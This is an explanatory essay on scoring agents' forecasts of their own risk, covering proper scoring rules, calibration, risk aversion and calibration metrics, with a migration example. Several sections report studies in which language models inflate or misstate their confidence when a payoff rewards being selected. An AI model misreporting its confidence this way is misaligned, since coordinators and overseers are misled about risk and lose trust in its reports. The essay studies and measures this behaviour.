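# Scoring agents' forecasts of their own risk: proper scoring rules, calibration, reputation and penalties for overconfidence

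## Background: an agent's forecast of its own failure

An agent, whether a person or an AI system, can forecast its own failure by stating, before it acts, the probability that the proposed action will go wrong. Whoever asked for the forecast can later score it against what happened and consider that score when weighing the agent's later forecasts.

Suppose a company wants to migrate its customer database to a new structure. A coding agent (a language model that can read files, write code and run commands) proposes a plan and estimates a 5% risk of failure. A second model reviews the plan and estimates 20%, and a human engineer reads it and estimates 40%. The company must decide whether to run the migration, and whom to believe next time. If postponing costs $1,000 and a failed migration costs $10,000, running it is cheaper on average whenever the risk is below 10%. The company should therefore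 go ahead if it trusts the agent's forecast and wait if it trusts either of the others.

The outcome of this one migration will be weak evidence about which of the three forecasters is best. If it fails, the engineer looks best, but a plan with a true risk of 5% still fails one time in twenty. Judging the forecasters requires many forecasts and careful attention to what each number means.

The number that the coding agent hands over is its *risk report*, r, here 0.05. Its stated confidence is the remainder, 0.95. Behind the report there is a *belief*, q, the probability that the agent itself assigns to failure. A report is truthful when r equals q, which concerns honesty only, since an agent can truthfully report a belief that is badly wrong. The *outcome* is 1 if the migration fails and 0 if it succeeds, provided that people have agreed beforehand what counts as failing. The *coordinator*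 is the person or program that receives the reports and decides who acts or whose answer counts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use nearly the same vocabulary for groups of language models that compete for a coordinator's limited attention. In their setup the coordinator sees r and never sees q, and most of the difficulties in scoring such reports start there. (Their probabilities are of being useful rather than of failing, so an exaggerated report is a higher number in their work and a lower one in the migration example.)

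### How it differs from forecasting an outside event

A coding agent that forecasts its own failure can affect whether it fails, and it may have a stake in what people decide based on the forecast. A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain has no influence over the weather and usually earns the same whatever people decide.

An agent may have better information about its own chance of failure than anyone else, because it wrote the plan and may have traces of which steps were guesses. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, similarly assume that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about other people's. With coding agents, more access to the work does not obviously produce a better forecast. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three leading models on 100 software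 tasks and had agents built on the same models estimate the chance of success, some before any code was written and some after seeing the finished patch. The earlier estimates tended to separate successes from failures slightly better, though the differences were small enough to be chance. In one task, about a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the early estimate was 45%, with a note that the main risk was getting one exact name right. The agent that reviewed the tidy finished patch estimated 82%, and the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution anchors reviewers.

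The agent can also affect the outcome, for example by choosing whether to rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. Its report can change the outcome as well. If the coordinator hears that the risk is 40% and orders a backup first, the risk is no longer 40%. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by fixing each agent's contribution before asking for its confidence, but this isn't always possible in a real workflow.

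And the agent may gain or lose by the decision. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an engineer who hears a coding agent's confidence on each new request, then either pays a fee to delegate the work or does it herself. The agent collects the fee whether or not the work succeeds. A low risk report therefore brings in money today and costs the agent something only later, through lost trust. It costs nothing at all if the engineer never delegates, because she sees how the agent would have done only when she lets it try. (Rain falls or stays away whatever the picnickers decide.)

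A stake in the outcome can also push a forecaster toward inaction. The engineer in the migration example may be the person the company wakes at night when the database goes down, and nobody will blame her for a migration that never ran. She may have a reason to overestimate the risk, so her 40% forecast needs as much scrutiny as the agent's 5%.

### Three faults that look alike in the record

Suppose the coding agent has by now forecast a 5% risk of failure for each of 200 migrations, and 40 of them (20%) failed. At least three different faults could produce that gap.

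- **A mistaken belief.** The agent really did put the risk at 5%, and it was wrong.
- **A truthful belief badly put into a number.** The agent had a fair sense of how risky the plans were, but turned "probably fine" into 5% where 20% was the right figure.
- **A deliberate misreport.** The agent put the risk at 20% and stated 5%, because plans with low numbers get approved.

The coordinator should respond differently to each problem. Better evidence may correct a mistaken belief. If the agent translates its belief into a number badly, a simple adjustment, such as reading 5% as 20%, is enough. The same adjustment works against a misreporting agent only until the agent learns to distort its numbers further.

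A mistaken belief can also be reasonable. In Moore and Healy's model, a student finishes a quiz with a noisy impression of how it went and sensibly estimates her score as somewhere between that impression and what she expected beforehand. If the quiz was harder than expected, her estimate will on average be too high, even though she reasoned correctly from the information she had. In the same way, a coding agent whose earlier migrations mostly went well would understate the risk of an unusually hard one.

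Long before language models existed, psychologists tried to separate errors in belief from errors in translating belief into a probability. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes a person who first feels some degree of doubt and then converts it into a probability, and who can err at either stage. An earlier training study gave some evidence of a translation problem, because nearly all of the improvement came after one round of feedback, as if people had learned to lower their numbers. But that improvement did not carry over to tasks with different content. Koriat and colleagues then tried a method without feedback. They had 68 volunteers answer two-choice general-knowledge questions, first in the ordinary way and then after writing out reasons for and against each answer. The volunteers' average stated probability exceeded their share of correct answers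 by 9.1 points the first way and 2.8 points the second. In a second experiment, writing one reason for the chosen answer had no effect, while writing one reason against it modestly improved the match between stated probabilities and results. The volunteers had not been taught anything about the probability scale, so a good part of the error must have been in their beliefs.

Choices are another source of evidence about belief. Koriat and colleagues cite earlier research in which subjects were wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed complete certainty, yet were willing to risk money on those answers. That would be odd if they were only pretending to be certain. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) similarly offered language models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. For each contract,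 the models estimated their probability of success and decided whether to accept. They overestimated their chances, but their decisions were roughly sensible given those estimates. This suggests that the models believed their inflated estimates, since a model that was only exaggerating its chances should have turned down more contracts.

The evidence isn't conclusive, though. After some experience of failure, several models accepted far fewer contracts but barely lowered their stated probabilities of success. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. But because the same dollar was at stake every time, the results would look much the same if the models had become less confident without reporting it.

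There is more direct evidence of something being lost on the way to the number in at least one small model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to state at each step of a simulated task how likely it was to succeed in the end. Before any special training, the model's answer at the first step was exactly 0.50 on every one of 64 test tasks. Yet the spread of the probabilities that the model gave to its possible next words, which an outsider can compute without asking for a forecast, predicted success better than the stated confidence did in all three simulated environments. (In one of them, a shopping site, the comparison means less: in a test there the untrained model gave a readable number in only 8% of samples, and Hathidara counted a missing number as 0.50.)

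To demonstrate a misreport, a researcher needs to know the model's belief, and the most direct way to know it is to supply it. Arghal and colleagues told a language model its true probability of success on each task, described the fee for being chosen, and let it signal either high or low confidence. The model signaled high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and almost never signaled low confidence on those it had been told it would probably complete. Zhou and colleagues instead recorded a model's initial confidence, held it and the evidence fixed, and asked again under a payoff that rewarded being selected. Stated confidence was 0.218 higher on average than when they repeated the question neutrally. Because the belief they recorded is itself an earlier report, this figure measures the effect of the incentive, not the gap between the final number and an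 inner state. Both experiments show that describing a payoff shifts a model's outputs, which is what a coordinator has to worry about, but they leave open whether anything like an intention lies behind the shift, so the word "deliberate" needs caution.

The faults can also add up in a single record. In a further test with multiple-choice mathematics questions, Arghal and colleagues no longer gave the model the true probabilities. The model stated an average confidence of 0.822 when asked plainly and got 72.6% of the questions right, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap was 0.192. About half of that gap existed before any incentive, but a coordinator who saw only the in-game answers could not have known that.

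### Two senses of overconfidence

People use the word "overconfident" for two patterns. A forecaster can be too extreme, rating low risks too low and high risks too high, or too optimistic, stating too little risk on average. The invented records below show the difference. Each forecaster rated the same 200 migrations. Of the 100 routine ones, 20 failed, and of the 100 difficult ones, 60 failed, for an overall failure rate of 40%.

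| Forecaster | Stated risk, routine (20% failed) | Stated risk, difficult (60% failed) | Average stated risk (40% failed) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 40% | accurate |
| B | 5% | 75% | 40% | too extreme, right on average |
| C | 10% | 40% | 25% | too optimistic |
| D | 5% | 5% | 5% | too optimistic, and the same number every time |

B's and C's forecasts need different corrections. If a coordinator adds 15 points to every report, C's forecasts come within five points of the actual failure rates for both kinds of migration. The same rule corrects B's routine forecasts but raises its forecast for difficult migrations from 75% to 90%, when only 60% of them failed. D is only slightly exaggerated. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for its chance of success before it started work, its answers averaged 99%.

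Much of the research measures only the average. Both Koriat and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues define overconfidence as the mean stated probability of success minus the actual rate of success, and forecaster B shows no error by that measure. Medical statisticians, who face the same problem when they predict disease, use two measures. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* uses a calibration intercept to show whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, and a calibration slope, where a value below 1 means that low risks are too low and high risks too high. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) uses "overconfident" only for a slope below 1, so the term would apply to B but not to C.

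Moore and Healy call undue optimism about one's own performance *overestimation* and undue certainty *overprecision*. They point out that the most common experiment cannot tell the two apart, which is part of the reason they are confused. Participants pick one of two answers and state a probability between 50% and 100% that they are right, so being too certain is the same as thinking too well of their performance. A risk report can range from 0 to 100%, so the two errors can occur separately. For example, a forecaster who gives a 95% chance of failure on tasks where 75% fail is both too certain and too pessimistic. Moore and Healy also describe *overplacement*, the mistaken belief that one is better than others, which matters when a coordinator asks several agents which of them should do a job. Overestimation does not necessarily lead to overplacement, since on hard tasks people tend to overestimate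 their own score and still wrongly think they did worse than everyone else.

### What counts as a reward

Schemes for improving risk reports nearly all work by attaching some reward to accuracy, and what that means depends on who is forecasting.

A company could pay the engineer according to how close her stated risks come to what happens, using a formula under which she earns most by being honest. Such formulas usually assume that she cares only about her average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) covers the case where that assumption fails, and where a rule that makes honesty the best choice for someone indifferent to risk may not do so for someone cautious. If she dislikes swings in pay, she may well report a risk closer to 50% than her true estimate of 40%, because a common formula pays the same at 50% whichever way the migration goes. She also cares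 about her standing, meaning whether colleagues act on her next warning. That can keep her careful, but it can also tempt her to give whichever number is easiest to defend afterwards.

For an AI model, a reward can be a training signal. In Hathidara's setup, the model states its confidence at each step of an episode that ends in success or failure. The training program then scores each statement against the result and adjusts the model's weights to make better-scoring statements more likely. The model does not receive or spend anything, so saying that it "has an incentive" to report honestly means that this kind of training makes honest reports more frequent. Training for other goals can also affect the reports. Arghal and colleagues cite research in which tuning a model on human approval produced flattery and manipulation, and they suggest that a model could come to inflate its confidence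 without anyone designing it to.

Reward can also mean influence over later decisions. Zhou and colleagues list exposure, a larger share of future work, and weight in the final decision as benefits that a coordinator gives agents based on their stated confidence. Whether any of this affects a particular model's behavior depends on how the system is built. Once training has fixed the weights, a poor track record can change the model's next report only if the text the model reads includes that record or a description of what is at stake. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the models could still see earlier contracts and their results, but some grew more careful while others hardly changed.

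A coordinator can still use the record without influencing the agent. *MARGIN* (2026) describes a system in which the answering models stay unchanged and the coordinator adjusts only how it interprets their stated confidence as evidence of their past accuracy comes in. If the coding agent has failed 20% of the time when it forecast a 5% risk, the coordinator can treat its next 5% forecast as 20%. In the migration example, that correction would be enough to postpone the work.

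## Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. Here that number is a loss, so lower is better. The rule is *proper* if an agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting its belief, whatever that belief is. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first asking, in 1950, how to score forecasters so that they could not gain by being dishonest. John McCarthy gave the modern definition of a proper scoring rule in 1956.

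### The Brier score

Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference (r − y)², where r is the reported risk and y is the outcome (1 for a failure). A coding agent that reports a 5% risk that a migration will fail loses 0.0025 if it works and 0.9025 if it fails. If the agent actually believes the risk is 20%, a truthful report would lose 0.04 or 0.64. The agent should therefore expect the 5% report to lose less four times in five, but the extra loss in the fifth case is larger than the total reduction in the other four.

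The general proof takes one line. An agent with belief q that reports r has an expected loss of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain r, so the report cannot change it. The term before it is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. An agent that believes the probability is 0.20 has an expected loss of 0.1825 if it reports 0.05 and 0.16 if it reports 0.20. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 0.15 gap between the agent's belief and the false report.

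The same algebra works with the actual failure rate in place of the belief. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, asks students to show that if two people forecast the same series of events, the one with the right probability gets the better score in the long run. A proper score therefore favors accuracy as well as honesty, but it can't be used to distinguish a mistake from a lie. An agent that reports 5% for migrations that fail 20% of the time loses the extra 0.0225 on average in either case.

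The leftover term q(1 − q) matters when a coordinator compares agents. An agent that correctly reports a 50% risk of failure on very uncertain jobs has an average loss of 0.25. An agent that reports 5% on easy jobs, 10% of which fail, has an average loss of 0.0925, even though it reports only half the true risk. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations.

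Forecasters often try to get around this with a *skill score*, which compares an agent's loss with that of a baseline forecast, but this can make a proper score improper. Suppose the baseline always says 20%, and the agent's loss is divided by the baseline's. The baseline loses 0.64 on a failure and only 0.04 on a success, so the division magnifies the agent's losses on successes far more than its losses on failures. On a single forecast, an agent that believes 20% does best by reporting about 1.5%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper for this kind of reason, though for the Brier version the gain from misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows. A coordinator can safely multiply every loss by the same positive constant, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, because neither changes the best report. *The geometry of proper scoring rules*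 treats two scores related in this way as equivalent.

### Why absolute error fails

Squaring the error may look like an unnecessary complication when the plain distance between report and outcome, |r − y|, is easier to explain. But the expected loss is then

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + (1 − 2q)r,

which is a straight line in r. A straight line has no low point in the middle, so the best report is always at one end. With a belief of 20%, the truth costs 0.32, a report of 5% costs 0.23, and a report of zero costs 0.20. Any agent that thinks failure less likely than success should report no risk at all, and any agent that thinks it more likely should report certain failure. A company that scored its coding agents this way would be asking for a pile of zeros.

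Scoring only whether the report fell on the right side of 50% has a different defect. An agent can't expect a better score by misreporting its belief, so the rule is proper, but an agent that believes the risk is 20% can expect the same score from reporting 1% or 49%. Most of the migration risks the company wants to know about are in that range.

### The log score and the general form

The other common strictly proper score is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It is −ln r after a failure and −ln(1 − r) after a success. As r changes, the expected loss has slope (r − q)/(r(1 − r)), which is negative when the report r is below the belief q and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest at r = q. An agent that believes 20% has an expected loss of 0.500 if it reports 20% and 0.640 if it reports 5%.

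There are infinitely many other proper scores, and they all have the same structure. Each report fixes two possible losses, one for failure and one for success. The agent's expected loss from that report, plotted against its belief, is a straight line between those two losses. A scoring rule is therefore a collection of lines, one for each report, and it is proper if the line for report q is the lowest at every belief q. The lowest points form a curve, H(q), which is the expected loss of a truthful agent. This curve arches upward because it is the minimum of straight lines, and each report's line touches it at that report's probability. For the Brier score, H(q) is q(1 − q), which is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle.

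The construction also works in reverse. Draw any arch, take the tangent at r, and read off its two ends:

- loss after a failure = H(r) + (1 − r)H′(r)
- loss after a success = H(r) − rH′(r)

Here H′(r) is the slope of the arch at r. The result is a proper score, and a strictly proper one if the arch has no straight stretches. McCarthy and later Leonard Savage found this characterization, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version. (They treat scores as rewards, which turns the arch upside down into a convex curve. This is why the literature says that every proper score comes from a convex function.)

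The picture also shows what a misreport costs. An agent with belief q that reports r has picked the line that touches the arch at r, and at q that line runs above the arch. The gap between them is the expected price of the misreport. Mathematicians call such a gap a *Bregman divergence*. For the Brier score it is (r − q)², the same in both directions. For the log score it is

q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)),

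known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and direction matters. Believing 20% and reporting 5% costs 0.140, while believing 5% and reporting 20% costs 0.094.

These differences can change which forecaster looks better. The table gives the scores of the four invented forecasters introduced earlier on their 200 migrations. 20% of the routine migrations and 60% of the difficult ones failed.

| Forecaster | Stated risk, routine | Stated risk, difficult | Average Brier score | Average log score |
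|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 0.2000 | 0.587 |
| B | 5% | 75% | 0.2225 | 0.684 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0.2250 | 0.649 |
| D | 5% | 5% | 0.3625 | 1.229 |

Both scores put A first and D last. But B, whose forecasts are too extreme, narrowly beats C under the Brier score and loses to C under the log score, mainly because B reported 5% for migrations that failed 20% of the time. As Waghmare and Ziegel explain, two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record, so whoever chooses the score has to decide which errors matter.

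### A score as a crowd of decision makers

One way to decide is to ask who will use the forecasts. The company in the migration example should postpone whenever the risk is above 10%. In hindsight, its mistake can be to postpone a migration that would have worked, which wastes $1,000, or to run one that fails, which costs $9,000 more than postponing. These regrets are 0.1 and 0.9 as fractions of the $10,000 cost of a failure. In general, a decision maker with threshold t has a regret of t after a needless postponement and 1 − t after a failure she let through.

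*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) shows that any proper score meeting mild technical conditions, as the Brier and log scores do, is a weighted sum of such regrets over decision makers with every possible threshold who all act on the same report. The result covers all simple choices between two actions. The Brier score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 a weight of 2. After a failure, the decision makers who had wrongly gone ahead then have a total weighted regret of (1 − r)², and after a success, those who had needlessly postponed have r². The log score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

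This makes the expected penalty for a misreport easier to interpret. If an agent believes 20% and reports 5%, it misleads only the decision makers whose thresholds lie between those numbers. Someone who would postpone at a 3% risk still postpones, and someone who would tolerate 50% still goes ahead. The company, whose threshold is 10%, is misled into running a migration with an expected loss of $2,000 when it could have postponed for $1,000. The Bregman divergence is the total harm to everyone misled, added up using the weights.

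It also shows why a right-side-of-50% score is not strictly proper. That score puts all its weight on the threshold of one half, but a strictly proper score must give some weight to every interval of thresholds, however small. If an interval has no weight, the agent can move its report within it without changing its score.

### Rare risks

The weights matter most when failure is unlikely and expensive. Suppose now that a failed migration would cost the company $10 million and postponing would cost $50,000, so the company's threshold for postponing is a 0.5% risk of failure. The agent believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1%. The company goes ahead, and its expected loss is $100,000 instead of $50,000.

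This tenfold understatement adds 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the agent's expected loss under the Brier score, and about 0.014 under the log score. If each unit of loss took $1,000 off a bonus, the understatement would cost the agent, on average, about 8 cents under the Brier score and $14 under the log score.

The two scores have different units, so it is fairer to compare misreports within each score. An agent that believes 50% and reports 40% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.010 and its expected log score by 0.020. Understating the rare risk worsens the expected Brier score by less than a hundredth as much as this ten-point misreport, and the expected log score by about 70% as much. At a threshold of 1%, the log score's weight is about 50 times the Brier score's. The difference between one failure in a hundred and one in a thousand barely affects the Brier score, so a company that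 cares about that difference has little reason to rely on that score.

Under the log score, an agent that reports a risk of exactly zero takes an infinite loss if the migration fails, and no later forecasts can bring its average loss back down. In principle, an agent that claims certainty and is wrong deserves this. But a person or a language model that answers in whole percentages may write "0%" for any risk below half a percent, and one such answer could make a long and mostly good record useless.

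The obvious remedy is to cap the loss, but some ways of doing this make the score improper. Suppose the coordinator limits the loss after a failure to 6.9, which is what a report of 0.1% would lose, and leaves the rest of the formula alone. Below 0.1%, lowering the report no longer increases the loss after a failure but still reduces the loss after a success. An agent that believes the risk is 0.2% now expects to lose 0.0144 by telling the truth and 0.0138 by reporting zero. Reporting zero also has a lower expected loss than telling the truth for every other positive belief up to about 0.27%. The capped score is therefore improper, and it encourages reports of zero, which are what made the cap necessary.

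Capping the report is better. If the coordinator treats anything below 0.1% as 0.1% and anything above 99.9% as 99.9% when computing both possible losses, no agent can gain by misreporting. In Schervish's terms, this removes the weight from the most extreme thresholds. The score remains proper but is no longer strictly proper, since an agent with a belief of 0.05% does equally well with any report from zero to 0.1%. A coordinator that needs a strictly proper score can keep some weight on the extreme thresholds, as long as the total is finite. For example, if it holds the weight below 0.1% constant at the log score's value for 0.1%, the agent's true belief is still the only best report in that range, and the largest possible loss for a report of zero is about 7.9.

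### Forecasters who dislike risk

All of this assumes that the agent cares only about its average loss, but an engineer may also dislike swings in pay. Suppose the company pays her a bonus based on the Brier score, $100 × [1 − (r − y)²]. If she believes the risk of failure is 40%, a truthful report earns her $64 if the migration fails and $84 if it succeeds, or $76 on average. Reporting 50% earns $75 either way. The truthful report pays $1 more on average but exposes her to a $20 swing, so a cautious engineer will move her report at least part of the way toward 50%.

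Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this pattern is general. Under any smooth, strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike, a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability between her belief and one half, unless her belief is exactly 0, ½ or 1. The more risk-averse she is, the closer her report is to one half. She earns less if the outcome she considers unlikely occurs, so an extra dollar is worth more to her in that case. Overstating that outcome's probability raises her pay if it occurs and lowers her pay if it doesn't.

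For the log score and exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, they give an exact formula. The odds she reports are her true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + αb), where α measures her risk aversion and b is the money at stake per unit of score. If αb equals 1, she reports the square root of her true odds, so a belief of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes a report of 33%, and a belief of 1% becomes a report of 9%.

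These errors are the opposite of the overconfidence that most people worry about in risk reports, and could hide some of it. The engineer still reports a higher risk when she believes the risk is higher, so the company can use her reports to rank plans from safest to riskiest. But it cannot safely compare them with its 10% threshold, because she would report a 5% risk as 19% and the company would stop a migration that should go ahead.

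Smaller stakes reduce the shading in this model. If αb is 0.1, she reports her 1% belief as only 1.5%. But smaller stakes also give her less reason to think carefully, and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that for other forms of risk aversion, shrinking the payments leaves the shading unchanged or even increases it.

A neater solution is to pay the engineer with a lottery ticket instead of a sum of money. The ticket wins a fixed $100 prize with probability 1 − (r − y)². Truthful reporting gives her a 76% chance of the prize, while a report of 50% gives her 75%. Since she can only win or not win, she should want the higher chance as long as she prefers winning, however much she dislikes variation in pay. The method does require her to care only about her overall chance of winning, and to see that the uncertainty about the outcome and the lottery draw combine into that single chance. It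 also requires a bounded score, because an infinite loss cannot be converted into a probability.

Without lotteries, the payments the company can design depend on what it knows about her. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* proves results for the case where the company knows her degree of risk aversion and the case where it doesn't, again for exponential utility. In the first case, the company can still design proper payments by applying the arch construction to a transformed version of each payment, which reflects how much the money is worth to her. Every proper rule for such a person has this form.

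If the company wants one payment rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion, it has very few options. An extremely risk-averse person looks only at the worst payment each report could bring. All reports between 0 and 1 must therefore have the same worst payment, or she would choose whichever had the best one. If two reports reach that worst payment in the same outcome, they must also pay the same in the other outcome, since otherwise everyone would prefer the report that paid more. That leaves at most two different pairs of payments. The rule can pay more when the outcome she called more likely occurs and less when it does not, or it can ignore her report. (Reports of exactly 0 or 1 allow some extra penalties.) The first kind of rule might reveal that she thinks the migration will probably succeed, but it could not distinguish a 5% risk from a 40% one.

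In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct payment rules for a company that can put an upper limit on the forecaster's risk aversion but doesn't know it exactly. These rules keep every misreport within any chosen margin, however small.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* also examines which proper rule gives a forecaster the most reason to investigate before reporting. Suppose the engineer starts at 50%, and reading the plan would move her to either 25% or 75%, with equal chances. All payments must lie between $0 and $1. If she is indifferent to risk, reading the plan raises her expected payment by about 6 cents under the bonus version of the Brier score, and by 25 cents under a rule that pays $1 when she is on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. The best rules for encouraging research all have this two-sided form, with the dividing line at her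 starting belief. Under these rules, a truthful report maximizes her expected payment, but so do some other reports, so eliciting exact probabilities calls for a somewhat different rule.

How much of this applies to AI systems depends on whether the model is trained on the score or told about the stakes. Training on the average score is risk-neutral by design, so it doesn't push forecasts toward one half. A model that reads about the stakes in its instructions might behave differently, as the models that refused contracts in tests by Barkan and colleagues seemed to.

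### The agent's only stake

Paying in lottery tickets removes the effect of an agent's attitude to risk, but not of any other interest it may have in the report. The proofs above compare only expected scores, so a proper rule guarantees honesty only when the score is the agent's sole stake in what it reports. Suppose a company charges its coding agent's developer $1,000 per unit of Brier score. The agent believes a migration has a 20% risk, and the company approves any migration with a reported risk below 10%. Reporting just under 10% adds about $10 (0.1² × $1,000) to the expected charge. If approval brings in a fee of more than that, the developer earns more from an agent that misreports, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

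## Calibration and how it is measured

An agent can get a poor average Brier score because its probabilities were wrong or because it couldn't tell risky jobs from safe ones, and the average doesn't show which. Calibration concerns the first problem. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur in the long run. A coding agent is therefore calibrated if 5% of the migrations to which it gives a 5% chance of failure do fail, 20% of those to which it gives a 20% chance, and so on for every probability it uses.

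Calibration compares reported probabilities only with how often the events happened, so its definition doesn't require a "true" probability of failure for any single migration. Dawid doubted that such a probability is usually meaningful.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To derive the split, put all forecasts with the same reported risk r into one group, and let f be the fraction of that group that failed. The group's average loss is

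f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = (r − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed failure rate in place of the belief. Now average over all the forecasts, so that larger groups count for more, and let F be the overall failure rate. Since f averages to F, the average of f(1 − f) is F(1 − F) minus the average of (f − F)². This gives

average Brier score = average of (r − f)² − average of (f − F)² + F(1 − F).

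The first term is the *calibration error*. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a high value means poor calibration. The second term, *resolution*, measures how well the reports sort jobs into groups with different failure rates. Higher resolution reduces the loss. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on how many jobs failed. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) reaches the same result through variances. Uncertainty is the total variance of the outcomes, and resolution is the part of it that the reports account for.

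The table applies the split to the four invented forecasters from earlier, who rated 100 routine migrations (20 failed) and 100 difficult ones (60 failed). A fifth forecaster, E, always reports the overall failure rate of 40%.

| Forecaster | Stated risk, routine / difficult | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% / 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.2000 |
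| B | 5% / 75% | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.2225 |
| C | 10% / 40% | 0.0250 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.2250 |
| D | 5% / 5% | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
| E | 40% / 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.2400 |

B and C have the same resolution as A because they separate the migrations equally well and only attach the wrong numbers. A coordinator who reads B's 5% as 20% and its 75% as 60% recovers A's forecasts. The best it can do with D is to read every 5% as 40%, which gives E's forecasts. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. In practice the repair will be less successful than the table suggests, because a correction based on a limited record also fits the chance variation in that record. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, splitting a score into reliability and resolution using a sample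 overstates how good the corrected forecasts would be.

E is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which migrations to run. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day. Suppose that postponing a migration costs $3,000 instead of $1,000 and a failure still costs $10,000, so the company should postpone when the risk is above 30%. With E's forecasts, it postpones all 200 migrations, at a cost of $600,000. With A's forecasts, it runs the routine migrations, loses $200,000 to failures, and spends $300,000 postponing the rest, for a total of $500,000. B's and C's forecasts lead to the same choices as A's, so using either saves the company $100,000 compared with using E's, even though B and C are miscalibrated.

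Their errors harm the company when its threshold lies between the reported and actual failure rates. At the original threshold of 10%, for example, B's reports of 5% lead the company to run routine migrations that it should postpone.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores split in the same way. Each score's Bregman divergence replaces the squared distances in the first two terms.

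### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping forecasts into bins of reported risk, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plotting one point for each bin. The horizontal axis shows the average reported risk in the bin, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of tasks that failed. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point above the diagonal means that the forecaster understated the risk. Both of C's points lie above it, while B's lie above it for routine migrations and below it for difficult ones.

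The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average vertical distance between its points and the diagonal, ignoring direction and weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. B is off by 15 percentage points in both bins, while C is off by 10 in one and 20 in the other. Both have an ECE of 0.15, although the diagram clearly shows the difference between them.

The expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the bins. Suppose an agent reports a 1% risk of failure on each of a hundred migrations and 9% on each of another hundred, and five fail in each set. If one bin covers 0 to 10%, the average report and the failure rate are both 5%, so the ECE is zero. If the two sets have separate bins, the ECE is 0.04. The first result would badly mislead a company deciding whether to accept a 3% risk.

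Narrow bins can make a calibrated agent look miscalibrated, because each bin contains few forecasts and chance alone moves the points off the diagonal. A perfectly calibrated agent with 200 forecasts, spread evenly over ten values from 5% to 95%, will have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07 on average. It would need roughly a hundred times as many forecasts to bring that down to 0.007. Comparing a new agent's ECE with an established agent's is therefore unfair to the new one.

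*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an agent knows and reports the exact probability that each job will fail. The probabilities all lie between one third and two thirds, and no two are the same. If every distinct report forms its own group, each group contains one job, which either failed or didn't, so the distance from the diagonal is always at least a third. The agent therefore has an ECE of at least 0.33 however long its record, while an agent that reports 50% every time has an ECE close to zero.

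One way to avoid choosing bins by hand is to assume that the failure rate never falls as the reported risk rises. The method in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) starts from the failure rate at each reported value and merges neighboring values wherever the higher report has the lower rate. The resulting curve converges on the true failure rates as the record grows. A diagram should also show how much scatter to expect from a calibrated forecaster. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends drawing that range as a band, and points inside it are not evidence of miscalibration.

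### Testing one agent's record

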